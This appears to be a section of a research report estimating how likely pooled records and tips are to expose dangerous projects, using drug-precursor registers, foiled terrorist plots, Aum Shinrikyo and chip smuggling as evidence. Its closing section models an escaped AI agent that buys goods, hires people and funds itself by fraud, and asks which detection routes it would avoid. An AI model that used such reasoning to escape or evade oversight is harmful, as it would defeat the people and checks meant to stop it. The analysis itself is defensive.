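Before using a higher value for *J*, the chance that joined warnings expose a project in time, an analyst needs to know whether anyone already pools the relevant records. Pooling can mean that a shop checks a shared register before each sale, that sellers send all their reports to one national office, or that an authority compares databases afterwards. These systems pool different information at different times, so they affect *f* and *s* differently.

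### A register that shops check before each sale

The National Precursor Log Exchange is an American register for cold medicines with an ingredient that criminals can turn into methamphetamine. The law limits how much one person may buy in a day and in a month. According to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), the register works like this:

1. The customer shows identification, and the shop assistant enters the details.
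2. The register adds up what that person has recently bought from every participating shop, including shops in other states.
3. If the sale would exceed the limit, the register tells the assistant to refuse it. Otherwise, the sale goes ahead and joins the customer's record.
4. Police can search the records, or put a watch on a named person and receive an e-mail when that person buys the medicine.

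The register combines sellers' records within seconds and doesn't depend on a shop assistant finding anyone suspicious. In 2011 it covered 11 states and blocked 435,406 sales, or 2.7% of attempts. CHPA (2025), the trade association for makers of non-prescription medicines, says that 38 states now require the register and that it blocked sales of nearly 2 million boxes in 2024.

Blocking a sale doesn't in itself detect a project, and may make detection harder. Indiana and Tennessee used to let sales over the limit go ahead and show police who had made them. Officers could then use the offence to get a warrant. After the two states switched to blocking sales, officials told GAO that suspects were harder to identify and investigations took longer. A refused sale could still help by delaying a project, which gives other people more time to notice it.

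The watch function is better for detection. A Tennessee task force put a watch on someone it already linked to illegal drugs, received an e-mail about a purchase, and found that the person had sold the medicine to someone making drugs in Mississippi. For a watched person, *f* is close to 1 and police are warned almost at once, but they must already know the name. Some officers told GAO that they found suspects through informants, complaints and traffic stops, and used the register only to gather evidence afterwards.

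A block by itself is weak evidence about the customer. A programme run by the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy seized 34 methamphetamine laboratories in 2023, according to the office's *High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas 2023 Efforts to Stop Methamphetamine Trafficking*. Even if there were 100 times as many laboratories, the register blocked more than 500 boxes for each of them in 2024. Some of the blocked customers may have been buying for larger drug makers, but most were probably ordinary people who had reached the limit. An authority that treated every block as a flag would have a very low *f*.

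### Whether the register reduced drug production

GAO found no drop in laboratory incidents in the three states that had tracked sales electronically the longest. An incident is the discovery of a laboratory, dump site, chemicals or glassware.

| State | Electronic tracking began | Incidents in 2007 | Incidents in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 114 | 1,006 |
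| Tennessee | 2006 | 603 | 2,326 |

GAO attributed the rise partly to organised group buying, which weakened a system that checks each person separately, and partly to a new production method. Incidents also rose nationally after 2007, so the table can't show what would have happened in these states without tracking. The figures are counts of discoveries, so a register that helped police find laboratories would raise them.

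American methamphetamine production later collapsed. The White House programme seized 5,000 laboratories in 2012 and 34 in 2023. NADDI, an association of investigators who work on medicine diversion, credits the register, which 45,000 shops were using by 2017. But over the same period, cheap and very pure methamphetamine from Mexico came to dominate the American market, which would have put small producers out of business anyway.

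Oregon (from 2006) and Mississippi (from 2010) required a prescription instead. Buyers then had to go through a doctor, who could ask questions, though no records were pooled. In GAO's statistical model, which allowed for factors such as policing and distance from the Mexican border, Oregon's rate of incidents fell by over 90% after the change. Mississippi's incidents fell by 66% from their peak.

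Carnevale Associates' *Pseudoephedrine Prescription Laws in Oregon and Mississippi* (2015) called the link between the laws and the decline spurious, because incidents had already been falling in Oregon, they also fell in neighbouring states, and imports made up for any lost production. GAO had reported falls in neighbouring states too, of 76% in California and 94% in Washington between 2005 and 2011, and acknowledged that two other studies disagreed with its result for Oregon. But Carnevale Associates compared trends without testing them statistically, while GAO used a model to try to separate the law's effect from other causes.

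Missouri offers a closer comparison, because only some of its towns and counties required prescriptions. From 2010 to 2011, incidents rose by nearly 7% across the state but fell by almost half in the south-east, where most of those towns and counties were. Producers might have moved elsewhere. Still, the evidence that requiring prescriptions reduced the number of laboratories is stronger than the evidence that the register did.

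Eddie Hawkins, a sheriff who helped write Mississippi's law, told The Commercial Dispatch (*Some citizens, pharmacists have reservations about over-the-counter pseudoephedrine*, 2022) that the goal "wasn't to solve the meth problem but to solve the meth lab problem". That fairly answers the point about imports. Mississippi and Oregon have since dropped the requirement and joined the register. CHPA (2021) welcomed Oregon's change because it made the medicines easier to buy.

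A register like this would do little to expose the example project with 100 contacts, because it adds up one person's purchases of one type of product, and none of the project's 30 purchases repeats an earlier order. A register would have to cover several kinds of goods and identify which combinations matter to link those purchases. Biosecurity researchers have proposed giving gene-synthesis firms, which make custom DNA, a shared view of orders.

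Deciding what a suspicious combination looks like is harder than handling the number of sales. Poindexter had the same difficulty with connecting the dots. American states already handle large volumes in their registers of prescriptions for controlled drugs, which doctors and pharmacists consult. Illinois PMP's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts 140.8 million queries in a year, and Iowa PMP shared data with 45 other states and territories in 2025.

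### One office that receives every report

In a country with a national contact point, sellers report strange orders to a single office. Staff there can check whether the same customer appears in earlier reports before they pass the case to investigators. The office pools these reports but not ordinary sales records, so it doesn't learn about sales that nobody found strange.

The United States has such a system for controlled drugs, in which distributors must report orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern to a central database run by the DEA, the federal drug agency. For explosives precursors in the EU, some of the best public evidence comes from the Netherlands. In *Evaluatie van de Wet precursoren voor explosieven*, Kruize and Gruter (2021) evaluated the Dutch system under the previous EU rules and interviewed 43 people from the organisations involved.

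Dutch companies send their reports to a desk at the tax authority's investigation service, which also receives reports about chemicals for making drugs. It forwards the relevant ones to a police desk for home-made explosives. From 2017 to 2020 the police desk registered 413 reports, about 100 a year, including a few from abroad and from other police channels. Six were about thefts or losses, and the rest were about suspicious transactions.

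At two reports a week, one officer could read every report and remember the customers' names, so *f* could be high and the officer would probably connect two flags about the same buyer. FinCEN receives far too many reports to do this without software.

But the number doesn't fit what companies told the evaluators. Some said they sent dozens of reports a year, and others hundreds. One company sending 200 a year would have sent 800 over the four years, nearly twice the police total. Kruize and Gruter thought the figures could agree only if most of the reports concerned drugs. Companies might also have exaggerated, or the first desk might have held back reports that the police would have wanted.

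Each possibility affects the estimate differently. If the reports were about drugs, nothing went missing. If the first desk forwards only 80% of the relevant reports, the chance that two flags about one project both reach the police is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. An analyst should therefore ask for the number of reports at each desk, since either total alone could mislead.

The evaluation also found that sellers of restricted chemicals could produce lists of their sales from their accounts. Kruize and Gruter knew of no company that compiled such lists in advance. The inspectorate asked for one only occasionally, when it already had a specific suspicion, so ordinary sales records stayed with the sellers.

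Countries also put their contact points in different kinds of organisation. The European Commission's list places Austria's in a police unit for drug crime, Czechia's in the national counter-terrorism agency and Latvia's in the state security service. A unit that mainly investigates drugs may recognise a drug maker more quickly than a plot. A report can also go unread if it falls outside the receiving section's usual work, as PST's handling of the customs list showed.

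### Comparing databases afterwards

An authority can also look for people who appear in two databases that different organisations keep for their own purposes. It needs legal access to both and a way to recognise the same person in each, such as a name and date of birth. Software then lists the matches, and an investigator looks into them.

Suppose a country has 50 million adults. Sellers have flagged 10,000 of them and banks have flagged 100,000. If the two kinds of flag are unrelated, the number of harmless people on both lists will be about:

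10,000 × 100,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 20

Suppose ten people are working on harmful projects, and each has a 30% chance of being on the sellers' list and a 10% chance of being on the banks' list. On average, three are on the sellers' list and 0.3 are on both. About one in 68 matches is someone working on a harmful project, compared with one in 3,300 names on the sellers' list alone. Investigators can easily look into 20 people, so *f* for a match could be close to 1.

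The drawback is that 90% of the harmful people on the sellers' list have no match. An authority that looked only at matches would miss them, so it would do better to use matching to decide which names to check first. Real flags are also seldom unrelated, because someone who runs a small business may place unusual orders and make unusual payments for the same innocent reason. If that made harmless matches five times as common, there would be 100 of them. Matching can also miss a person whose name is spelled differently in two records, or confuse two people who share a name.

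Several governments have made matching records easier since 2025. In March 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another. The order's stated purpose was to find waste, fraud and abuse, so it doesn't by itself assign anyone to look for physical projects.

The European Commission's counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026 relies on linked databases of visas, travel authorisations and border crossings. These could reveal that a known suspect has entered the EU, but they don't record purchases. The agenda also plans a Europol database of digital fingerprints, which would let online platforms recognise copies of known terrorist material. Fingerprints can match only material an authority has already seen, so they would not reveal an unknown project.

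Work on trade data is more relevant. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) published a report on export controls intended to improve the sharing of national licensing decisions. If one country has refused to license a sale, officials elsewhere could use that information when the same buyer tries to order from their exporters. The draft EU rules on drug precursors would also link precursor controls to the customs system, so that authorities share import and export data automatically. That could improve *s*, because officials would no longer have to ask for each record.

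### Sharing and sorting bank data

Banks normally see only their own customers' accounts, so a chain of payments through several banks may look ordinary to each of them. Since April 2024, a platform run by Singapore's central bank has let six large banks there share details of customers who show several warning signs. The financing of weapons of mass destruction is one of the platform's three priorities. In the EU, the new anti-money-laundering regulation will allow banks to form partnerships to share information from July 2027, mainly for higher-risk customers.

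The Bank for International Settlements tested pooled analysis in 2023 with invented payment data. Pooling found up to three times as many complex money-laundering schemes as when each bank analyzed its own data, with up to 80% fewer false positives. These are the best results among several methods. They also depend on how realistic the invented schemes were, a weakness shared by the tests that Poindexter planned.

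Machine learning can sort flags so that people read the most promising ones first. The need is growing. Dutch firms reported nearly 3.5 million unusual transactions in 2024, up from 2.3 million a year earlier, mostly because payment firms, crypto exchanges and credit-card companies sent more. Google, which sells such software, said in 2023 that it had helped HSBC find two to four times as much suspicious activity with 60% fewer alerts.

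That result concerns a bank's own alerts, before anyone reports them, and the bank was looking for ordinary financial crime. Mass-harm projects are too rare to learn from, as Jonas and Harper objected, so a program trained on past reports might rank an unfamiliar kind of report near the bottom. An agency's adoption of machine learning is not by itself a reason to raise *f* for such a project. A test with planted reports would be better evidence.

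### What pooling costs

Most people whom a pooled system flags will be innocent, for the base-rate reasons above. The harm to them depends on what happens next. A customer at an American pharmacy usually goes home without the medicine. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements*, a study of a similar register in Western Australia, notes that such barriers may affect the quality of life of people with a legitimate need. Someone on a list of matches may instead get a visit from the police, or stay in an intelligence file for years without knowing why.

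Civil-liberties groups also object to the search itself. Stanley (2003), in *Terrorist Information Awareness*, put the American Civil Liberties Union's case against Poindexter's programme to a Pentagon advisory committee. Stanley argued that a search of everyone's purchases, even one that finds nothing, breaks the American legal tradition that the government may not spy on people unless it suspects them individually. An analyst who searches for people who have recently bought several garden hoses is in effect questioning everyone in the database about garden hoses, without giving anyone a chance to explain.

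He also predicted that the targets of such a system would expand from terrorists to murderers to thieves. A register can expand in a similar way. Louisiana reclassified two medicines used in abortions as controlled drugs, so its prescription register now has to record who receives them, according to the Louisiana Board of Pharmacy (2025). Registers can also shrink, and Louisiana's stopped collecting marijuana sales in January 2025.

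Pooling also makes data theft more serious. In 2015 the U.S. Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. To get the same information from separate employers, a thief would have had to break into thousands of systems. A leak from a police database could also reveal whom the police are watching.

The most convincing reply from supporters of pooling is that a system doesn't need everyone's records. A short list of dangerous goods affects few customers and, as in the earlier example of a small group, also raises *f*. However, such a list would cover only three of the example project's 100 contacts.

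Deleting records quickly limits misuse and theft but, as in the stored-records example, also lowers the chance of detecting a long project. A compromise is to delete records of ordinary sales quickly and keep records of reported sales longer, with a judge or inspector checking that the reports justify keeping them.

Another option is to match records without revealing names. Each organisation uses the same secret method to turn its customers' details into codes, and the authority sees only the codes that appear on both lists. In the example with 50 million adults, it would learn the identities of about 20 people instead of about 110,000. The method has to stay secret because anyone who had it could convert a list of the whole population into codes and look people up.

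Stanley had already rejected this kind of reply. He thought people who know that a computer is checking everything they do will behave as if someone is watching, whether or not it shows their names to anyone. He also saw no real difference between one central database and many separate ones that an official can search together. Hiding names reduces the damage from a leak or a dishonest official, but it doesn't meet the objection to searching people without suspicion. A contact point comes closer to meeting it, because each report starts with a seller who found a particular order strange.

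### Questions about a particular system

The following questions help an analyst decide whether a system would raise *f* or *s* for a given project.

- **Which contacts does it cover?** A register of one product has no effect on *f* or *s* for a payment, a hire or a purchase of anything else.
- **Does it collect every sale or only the suspicious ones?** If it collects only reports, it can't join contacts that nobody flagged.
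- **What happens after a match?** *f* rises only if the match goes to a named team with the authority to investigate. A refused sale that nobody looks into leaves *f* unchanged.
- **How many matches does that team receive, and how many can it check?** If the team receives more matches than it can check, *f* falls unless it can tell which ones matter.
- **How long does it take from the contact to the start of an inquiry?** Seconds at the counter don't help if the result then waits five months for an owner. The whole delay determines *s*.
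- **How long does the system keep records?** If it deletes them before a second warning arrives, the two can't meet.
- **Has anyone tested it with planted cases?** The most useful result is the share of planted projects that investigators reached in time, because it measures the whole chain. The number of sales blocked or records searched doesn't.

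## Checking the estimate against plots that were stopped or missed

In the running example, a project with 100 contacts has a 9.5% chance of being detected in time, or 14% with a small allowance for joined warnings. The authorities have stopped a much higher share of known terrorist plots against American targets, about four in five. But investigators usually found these plots because somebody talked or because they were already watching someone involved, and rarely because of a purchase, shipment or payment.

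### How investigators found 68 plots

Strom and colleagues compiled 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, using news reports, court records, research databases and lists kept by advocacy groups. They included plots with any motive, as long as the plotters intended to kill people or do catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. In 18 cases the plotters at least attempted the attack. The authorities foiled the other 68 plots, or 79%, before an attempt.

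For each foiled plot, the researchers recorded the first clue that gave the authorities reason to suspect a future attack.

| First clue | Plots | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a specific plot | 29 | 12 tips from the public, 12 approaches to an undercover agent or informant, 3 online appeals, 2 direct threats |
| Link to a known suspect | 17 | For example, a suspect under surveillance meets someone new |
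| Criminal investigation | 12 | 6 crimes that supported the plot, such as robbery, and 6 ordinary offences |
| Suspicious activity | 10 | For example, paramilitary training, extremist rants or suspicious documents |

Members of the public supplied the first clue in 20 cases, federal law enforcement in 20, state and local police in 15 and intelligence agencies in 13. The 12 tips and 12 approaches to agents or informants are more like hires than purchases, because somebody usually learned of the plan by dealing directly with the plotters. This supports giving hires a higher *a* than payments, although hired workers may know less about the plan than these people did.

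None of the 68 investigations began with a report that somebody was buying or storing suspicious material. Such material mattered later, when searches found weapons, explosives or components and gave the authorities enough evidence for a full investigation. Strom and colleagues called it an open question why reports of stockpiling never came first. Sellers may have noticed nothing (a low *a*), or the police may have ignored their reports (a low *f*). Another clue may also have come first. For example, a plotter who asks an informant for explosives may be arrested before any shop becomes suspicious.

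An analyst can still use the zero to test the guesses for listed goods. At the top of both ranges, with *s* at 50%, one such purchase has a 13.5% chance of exposing the project in time. At that rate, if 20 of the 86 plots got as far as one such purchase, sellers' reports should have exposed two or three of them, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5.5%. That chance would be 94% at the bottom of both ranges and 54% with a *q* of 3%.

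The top of the range therefore looks too high for the United States in that decade, but we can't tell from the record whether the middle or the bottom is more accurate. The figure of 20 is a guess, and the test is weaker evidence about the EU, where sellers now have firmer duties.

### Clues in the attacks that went ahead

Strom and colleagues found references to usable clues in 7 of the 18 attacks. In four of these, including 11 September, officials disregarded the clue or didn't pass it to the right agency. Almost a year before the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, police prepared an application to search the home of one of the attackers, who had reportedly bragged online about building bombs, but they never carried out the search. In 2009 a father told State Department officials that he was worried about his son's extremist views and possible travel to Yemen. Because the information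 wasn't specific enough, the son's name went into one database but not into the one used for screening, and he later tried to bomb an airliner.

In the other three cases, the attackers were already under investigation or court supervision. French officials found one of them suspicious partly because of how he had paid for his airline ticket. They questioned and screened him, found nothing, and let him fly the next day with explosives in his shoes. This time a purchase did help raise suspicion, but the immediate follow-up didn't reveal the plot. The delay may still have saved lives, because it probably helped prevent the explosives from detonating.

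Of the 86 plots, 75 had a known clue, and the authorities stopped 68 of those, or 91%. This doesn't show that *f* is very high, because a foiled plot is by definition one in which somebody acted on a clue. Any earlier warnings that officials ignored seldom become public when a plot is foiled, whereas inquiries and journalists look for them after an attack.

### Precise tips or joined records

Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, examined 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans at home and abroad between 1987 and October 2010. Police, intelligence agencies or other outsiders stopped 128 of them. In 15 cases the attackers tried and failed, in nine the plotters gave up, and in 24 the public sources were too limited or contradictory to explain the failure.

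Eighty-nine of the 128 plots were mainly domestic, and 66 of those came to light at least partly through informants, undercover agents or tips from the public. Intercepted communications played a part in 11, and chance encounters with police in eight. Dahl thinks agencies stop attacks when they obtain "very precise" information about a specific plot, and that they have probably not yet collected the information they will need to stop the next one. He concludes that the usual account of intelligence failure, in which agencies hold the clues but don't connect them, is wrong.

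A precise tip can come from an ordinary source, as it did in the plot against Fort Dix. In January 2006 the plotters took a videotape of their weapons training to an electronics shop to have it copied onto a DVD. An employee watched it and was unsure whether it was a real threat. The next day he told his managers and called the police. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months before the arrests.

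This counts as a flagged purchase under the definition of a contact, even though copying a tape is not dangerous. An analyst who considered only the goods would have set its *a* near zero.

Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014), in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about connecting clues. They studied 225 people linked to al-Qaeda or inspired by it, most of whom American prosecutors had charged with terrorism offences since 2001. Tips from relatives or the local community started 40 investigations, informants started 36, and reports of suspicious activity from other people started 19, or 8.4%. The public record was unclear in 62 cases. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for plots, because some of the 225 had only raised money or given other support.

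The National Security Agency's bulk collection of American phone records was the closest thing to a pooled register in these data. It played an identifiable role in at most four of the 225 cases, all part of one fundraising investigation. The FBI waited two months after receiving the relevant phone number to begin investigating. Bergen and colleagues thought the main problem was that officials didn't understand or share the information they already had. Their examples included two of the 11 September hijackers and David Headley, a Chicago man who helped plan the 2008 attacks in Mumbai.

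These conclusions are compatible because Dahl's evidence comes from plots that failed, while Bergen and colleagues chose their examples from attacks that succeeded. If agencies are bad at joining warnings, they will rarely stop plots that way, even if doing so might have helped in the cases they missed. Dahl's evidence gives good reason to assume that *J* is low today, but it does little to show that better systems couldn't raise it.

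The data from Strom and colleagues allow a rough check on *J*. Links to other investigations or databases were decisive in stopping three plots, and 18 others reached the point of attack. If no single clue would have stopped any of these 21, joined information stopped 14% of them. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be from about 3% to 36%, so the 5% assumed earlier is possible but unconfirmed. In all three plots stopped this way, investigators had a suspect's name to look up, so the rate is probably lower for an unknown project.

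### How far plots had progressed

*Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), a research brief from START, a centre at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots from 1993 to 2017. Some kind of intervention wholly or partly foiled 82% of them. For 114 plots, the researchers could establish the stage at which the authorities discovered them.

| Stage at discovery | Plots |
|---|---|
| Communicating the intention | 61 |
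| Acquiring the means | 13 |
| Practice and training | 1 |
| Plan laid out | 6 |
| Carrying out the attack | 30 |
| After the fact, for example through an unrelated arrest | 3 |

The authorities found 13 (25%) of the 53 plots still undetected when acquisition began. They found far more plots at the talking stage, but comparing the counts is misleading because they already knew about 61 plots before acquisition, which left fewer to find. If each of the 53 plots involved ten contacts during acquisition, a 25% overall detection rate would imply a *q* of about 2.8%. With 50 contacts, *q* would be about 0.6%.

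Both figures are higher than the 0.1% in the running example, but they probably overstate how much sellers, carriers and banks contribute to detection. For example, an informant may have exposed a plot while its members were buying things. Surveillance and informants were the main means of stopping 65% of the foiled plots, while community tips accounted for 14%. Plots also don't always follow the same order of stages, and some need very little equipment.

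A late arrest did not always mean that a plot had nearly succeeded. Of the 61 plots discovered when somebody communicated the intention, the authorities allowed 12 to continue until the final stage. In most of these, undercover officers had supplied fake weapons and were waiting for the plotters to use or collect them.

Even START's data, the most recent of these collections, leave out almost nine years of changes in how people shop, pay and hire.

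### Two companies report one order

The case of Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas, began with a purchase, and the earlier American record has no cases of that kind. He spent several months in late 2010 and early 2011 acquiring nearly all the chemicals for a powerful explosive, according to the appeal court's opinion, *USA v. Khalid Aldawsari* (Davis, 2014).

On 1 February 2011 a supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012). He had asked for delivery to a freight company, which sent the order back and called the police. ABA Journal's *'Lone Wolf' Saudi, Studying in Texas, Is Charged in Alleged Explosives Plot* reported that both firms alerted the authorities on the same day. The FBI then searched his apartment and computer and found evidence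 of his intentions and a list of possible targets. It arrested him on 23 February, 22 days after the reports.

The prosecutor, Sarah Saldaña, said that Aldawsari "may well have gone undetected" without the private citizens who reported him. His case shows that a seller's report can start a quick investigation. An analyst also shouldn't treat a purchase and its delivery as fully independent chances of detection, because both firms were worried about the same order. If it had looked normal, neither would have had much reason to call.

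His earlier purchases, in December 2010, had gone through. The order that raised the alarm came while he still lacked a necessary ingredient, so the FBI had time to act. If the first report had come after he had everything, the same 22 days might have been too long. When the supplier questioned him, he cancelled the order and placed one with another company, so refusing the sale without reporting it might have achieved little.

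An estimate of *a* based only on cases like this will be too high. A plot enters a collection of seller-detected plots only if at least one purchase drew a report. A plotter who made ten purchases therefore contributes an apparent rate of at least 10%, even if the true rate is lower.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group founded in 1984, released nerve gas in Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The subway attack killed 14 people and injured thousands. The group had obtained chemicals through companies it controlled, and people had complained about its activities for years.

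A lawyer who represented former Aum members disappeared with his wife and baby son in 1989, and an Aum badge was found at their home. A resident near one of the group's Tokyo sites told The Independent that fumes had put several neighbours in hospital, and thought that action two years earlier might have prevented the subway attack. Schreiber (2026), in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway*, quotes David Kaplan, a journalist who co-wrote a book about the group (not the Kaplan of the queueing model), as saying that police failed to follow up complaints of fraud, intimidation, kidnapping and even murder.

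RAND, an American research institute, emphasises that Japanese police could not legally use preventive surveillance and that the domestic intelligence service had been set up to watch communists. It says these limits let the group build up large stocks of money and weapons without raising police suspicion. Kaplan criticises a different failure, because the complaints he lists already justified ordinary criminal investigations. In the model's terms, the group drew many flags over the years, but *f* was very low.

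After the Matsumoto attack, the purchases did become a clue. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* reviews a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, who was then in charge of criminal affairs at Japan's National Police Agency. It gives this sequence:

- **Early August 1994:** Police learned that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making the gas.
- **End of September:** Police in one prefecture told the national agency about a complaint that fumes had killed plants near an Aum site in another.
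- **7 October:** The agency ordered two prefectural forces to collect soil samples.
- **16 November:** Its laboratory confirmed traces of the nerve gas.
- **February 1995:** Aum members kidnapped a man in Tokyo, who died. The police then set a raid for 22 March.
- **20 March:** The group attacked the subway.

The police had therefore connected purchase records, a complaint and a laboratory result four months before the subway attack, but 124 days after the laboratory's finding they still had not carried out the raid. Senior officials feared for their officers' safety and needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency. They also wanted experienced investigators from Tokyo, who had no jurisdiction until the group committed a crime there. Unlike the Norwegian security service, which lost 146 days because nobody took charge of a warning, the Japanese police knew the matter was serious but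 still ran out of time.

One officer told the reviewer that nobody could have foreseen or prevented the attack. Kakimi was more critical, telling The Japan Times (2025), "We were completely behind". Yuji Nakamura, a lawyer for survivors and bereaved families, said the attack could have been prevented, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. The November result makes the officer's claim hard to accept, although it doesn't prove that an early raid would have been safe.

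The group may also have attacked because it expected the raid. On 16 March a magazine reported that the police were preparing one, and six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo force. The simple formula for *s* assumes that an inquiry doesn't affect when a project finishes. If the people behind the project learn of the inquiry and hurry, *s* will be lower than the formula gives.

The fullest study of the group's weapons programmes, led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig and published by the think tank CNAS (2011), drew on interviews with former leaders of the group. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reported that the study called the police pursuit "remarkably lax" but found that occasional police action had made the group shelve its weapons work several times. Follow-up can therefore delay a project without exposing it.

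Aum Shinrikyo shows that many outside contacts don't always bring a project to light. The contacts accumulated for years, but the police started to connect them only after people had died in Matsumoto. This is a single case, and it is famous because detection failed, so it can't show how often long projects escape notice.

### Smuggled AI chips

Chip smuggling involves repeated illicit buying on a much larger scale, so it offers a test of the estimate. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators he believed computers with the company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Members of both parties questioned him about the smuggling (Hendrix, 2026,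 *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Lawmakers worry that Chinese companies obtain the chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Huang blamed a supply chain with many tiers, according to Cirrone (2026), in *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*. This fits the sceptics' description of scattered traces, since a manufacturer may know its direct customers well but know little about who buys from them. The chips are also a favourable case for detection because officials already know which goods to look for.

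Nobody has established how many chips get through. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reported after the hearing that the scale of the shipments remained unknown. A count of seizures would not be enough to estimate it, because 100 seized shipments could be half of 200 or 1% of 10,000.

Even good figures would need careful interpretation, because a trade can survive losses that would end a project. Suppose officers catch one shipment in ten. Smugglers who send 100 shipments lose ten on average and may still make a profit. If each of a project's 100 contacts independently had the same 10% chance of exposing the whole plan in time, the project's chance of escaping detection would be only about one in 38,000. The survival of chip smuggling therefore shows that people can go on buying restricted goods after the authorities have learned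 of the trade, but not that *q* is tiny.

### Whether size and length raised the risk

If every extra participant adds to the risk, groups should get caught more often than people acting alone. The American plots from 1999 to 2009 suggest that they were.

| Who was plotting | Plots | Attacks attempted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 35 | 10 | 29% |
| Small group | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Large group | 25 | 5 | 20% |

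Strom and colleagues give 28 small-group plots in one place, but their categories add up to 26. Groups of all sizes attempted 16% of their attacks, compared with nearly 30% for lone plotters. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide roughly 15% of the time. The risk of detection also doesn't rise steadily with group size, since large groups got further than small ones. Most of the plots credited to large organisations were the work of a few people with a lot of independence.

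The table also tests the rule for combining risks. The authorities stopped 71% of lone plotters. If each member of a group added an independent risk of that size, the authorities would have stopped 92% of two-person groups and even more of the larger ones. They stopped 84% of groups. Members share many of the same risks, so a second person adds less than a full second chance of detection.

START also found that lone attackers succeeded more often. 63% of the people it classed as definite or possible lone wolves had some success. But its definition of a true lone wolf excludes anyone who met people they took for fellow believers. A lone plotter who confides in an undercover officer at such a meeting is therefore not counted, which makes the remaining lone wolves look harder to detect than solitary plotters in general.

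The evidence on plot length is weaker. None of these collections records how many purchases each plot involved, and the durations Kaplan estimated end at the arrest or the attack, so they can't show whether longer plots ran more risk. START found that bombings were more common among the foiled attacks and armed assaults among the successful ones. Bombings usually take more preparation, so this finding fits the argument that more contacts bring more risk. But bombings can also fail for technical reasons, and plotters who need help with a bomb may ask an informant.

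A proper test would need the start date and number of contacts for every plot, whether or not the authorities stopped it. Researchers could then compare the chance of detection in the tenth month with the chance in the first, among plots still undetected at the start of each month.

### Plots missing from the data

The 79% is a share of known plots, and it depends heavily on which plots researchers include. Strom and colleagues left out more than 135 attacks on property by animal-rights and environmental groups because these were not meant to kill anyone. The authorities had stopped none of them beforehand. Including them would lower the share of plots stopped to about 31%. The researchers explain that the police give such attacks a lower priority, so the difference partly reflects a difference in *f*.

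Plots stopped in secret have the opposite effect, making the share stopped look too low. Intelligence agencies may stop a plot and never announce it, while an attack that kills people is hard to hide. If the authorities had secretly stopped another 20 plots, the share stopped would be 83%. Secrecy could also hide cases where the authorities succeeded in joining records, which would make *J* look lower than it is.

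Abandoned plots are even harder to count. Dahl found only nine, but plotters who give up without being noticed have no reason to tell anyone. If there were 50 such plots between 1999 and 2009, the authorities stopped only half of all the plots that began. Abandoned plots matter to an estimate of *q* because each one involved contacts that didn't expose it, though a count of attacks can leave them out.

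Some foiled plots might never have become dangerous. Dahl notes that terrorists talk about far more operations than they can carry out, and that only about one in five federal cases against people labelled international terrorists in the five years after September 2001 led to a conviction. Twelve of the 68 foiled plots came to light when somebody approached an undercover agent or informant. If none of those 12 would have become dangerous without the agent's or informant's help, removing them changes the share only slightly, to 76%. The same problem may affect other plots that informants joined later.

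The plotters' lack of skill is a larger concern. People who hand a shop their training video or ask a stranger for explosives are easier to find than people who do neither, and plotters who are easy to find dominate any list of foiled plots. Only seven of the 86 plots involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the record contains very little about projects capable of mass harm. The 79% detection rate comes from plotters who often gave themselves away, which makes it a poor guide to the chance of detecting a skilled group that has told nobody its plans.

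## Adjusting the estimate when the buyer is an AI agent

When the buyer is an AI agent, an analyst has to remove some of the usual routes to detection and add others. People who plot an attack often give themselves away by talking about it, but an AI agent won't confide in friends or be stopped by police while driving. However, it needs people to do the physical work, and any of them may wonder what the work is for and report it.

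### Clues that might disappear

Of the 68 foiled American plots, 12 came to light through tips from the public, 17 through links to known suspects and six through ordinary offences. If the authorities had missed all 35 of these, they would have stopped 33 of the 86 plots, or 38% instead of 79%. This is a rough estimate of how far the share might fall if the plotter were software. It is probably too pessimistic, because investigators who missed the first clue might have found a second. Strangers can also give tips, as one did in the Fort Dix plot, and an agent deals with strangers all the time.

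Other clues that expose human plotters could also expose an AI agent. Some plotters asked an undercover agent or informant for help, and an AI agent looking for help online could make the same mistake. An AI agent that funds itself through fraud could attract a fraud investigation. If a company notices that one of its agents has escaped and keeps records of how that agent writes and works, investigators might have a suspect from the first day.

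The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes watching for such cases the way intelligence agencies watch for an attack. It lists seven warning signs, such as deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission, which includes recruiting people to help. Three or more signs in a single case are one mark of level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Most of these signs would appear first at the company running the agent, and a seller or bank would probably never see them.

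### Agents that run shops and events

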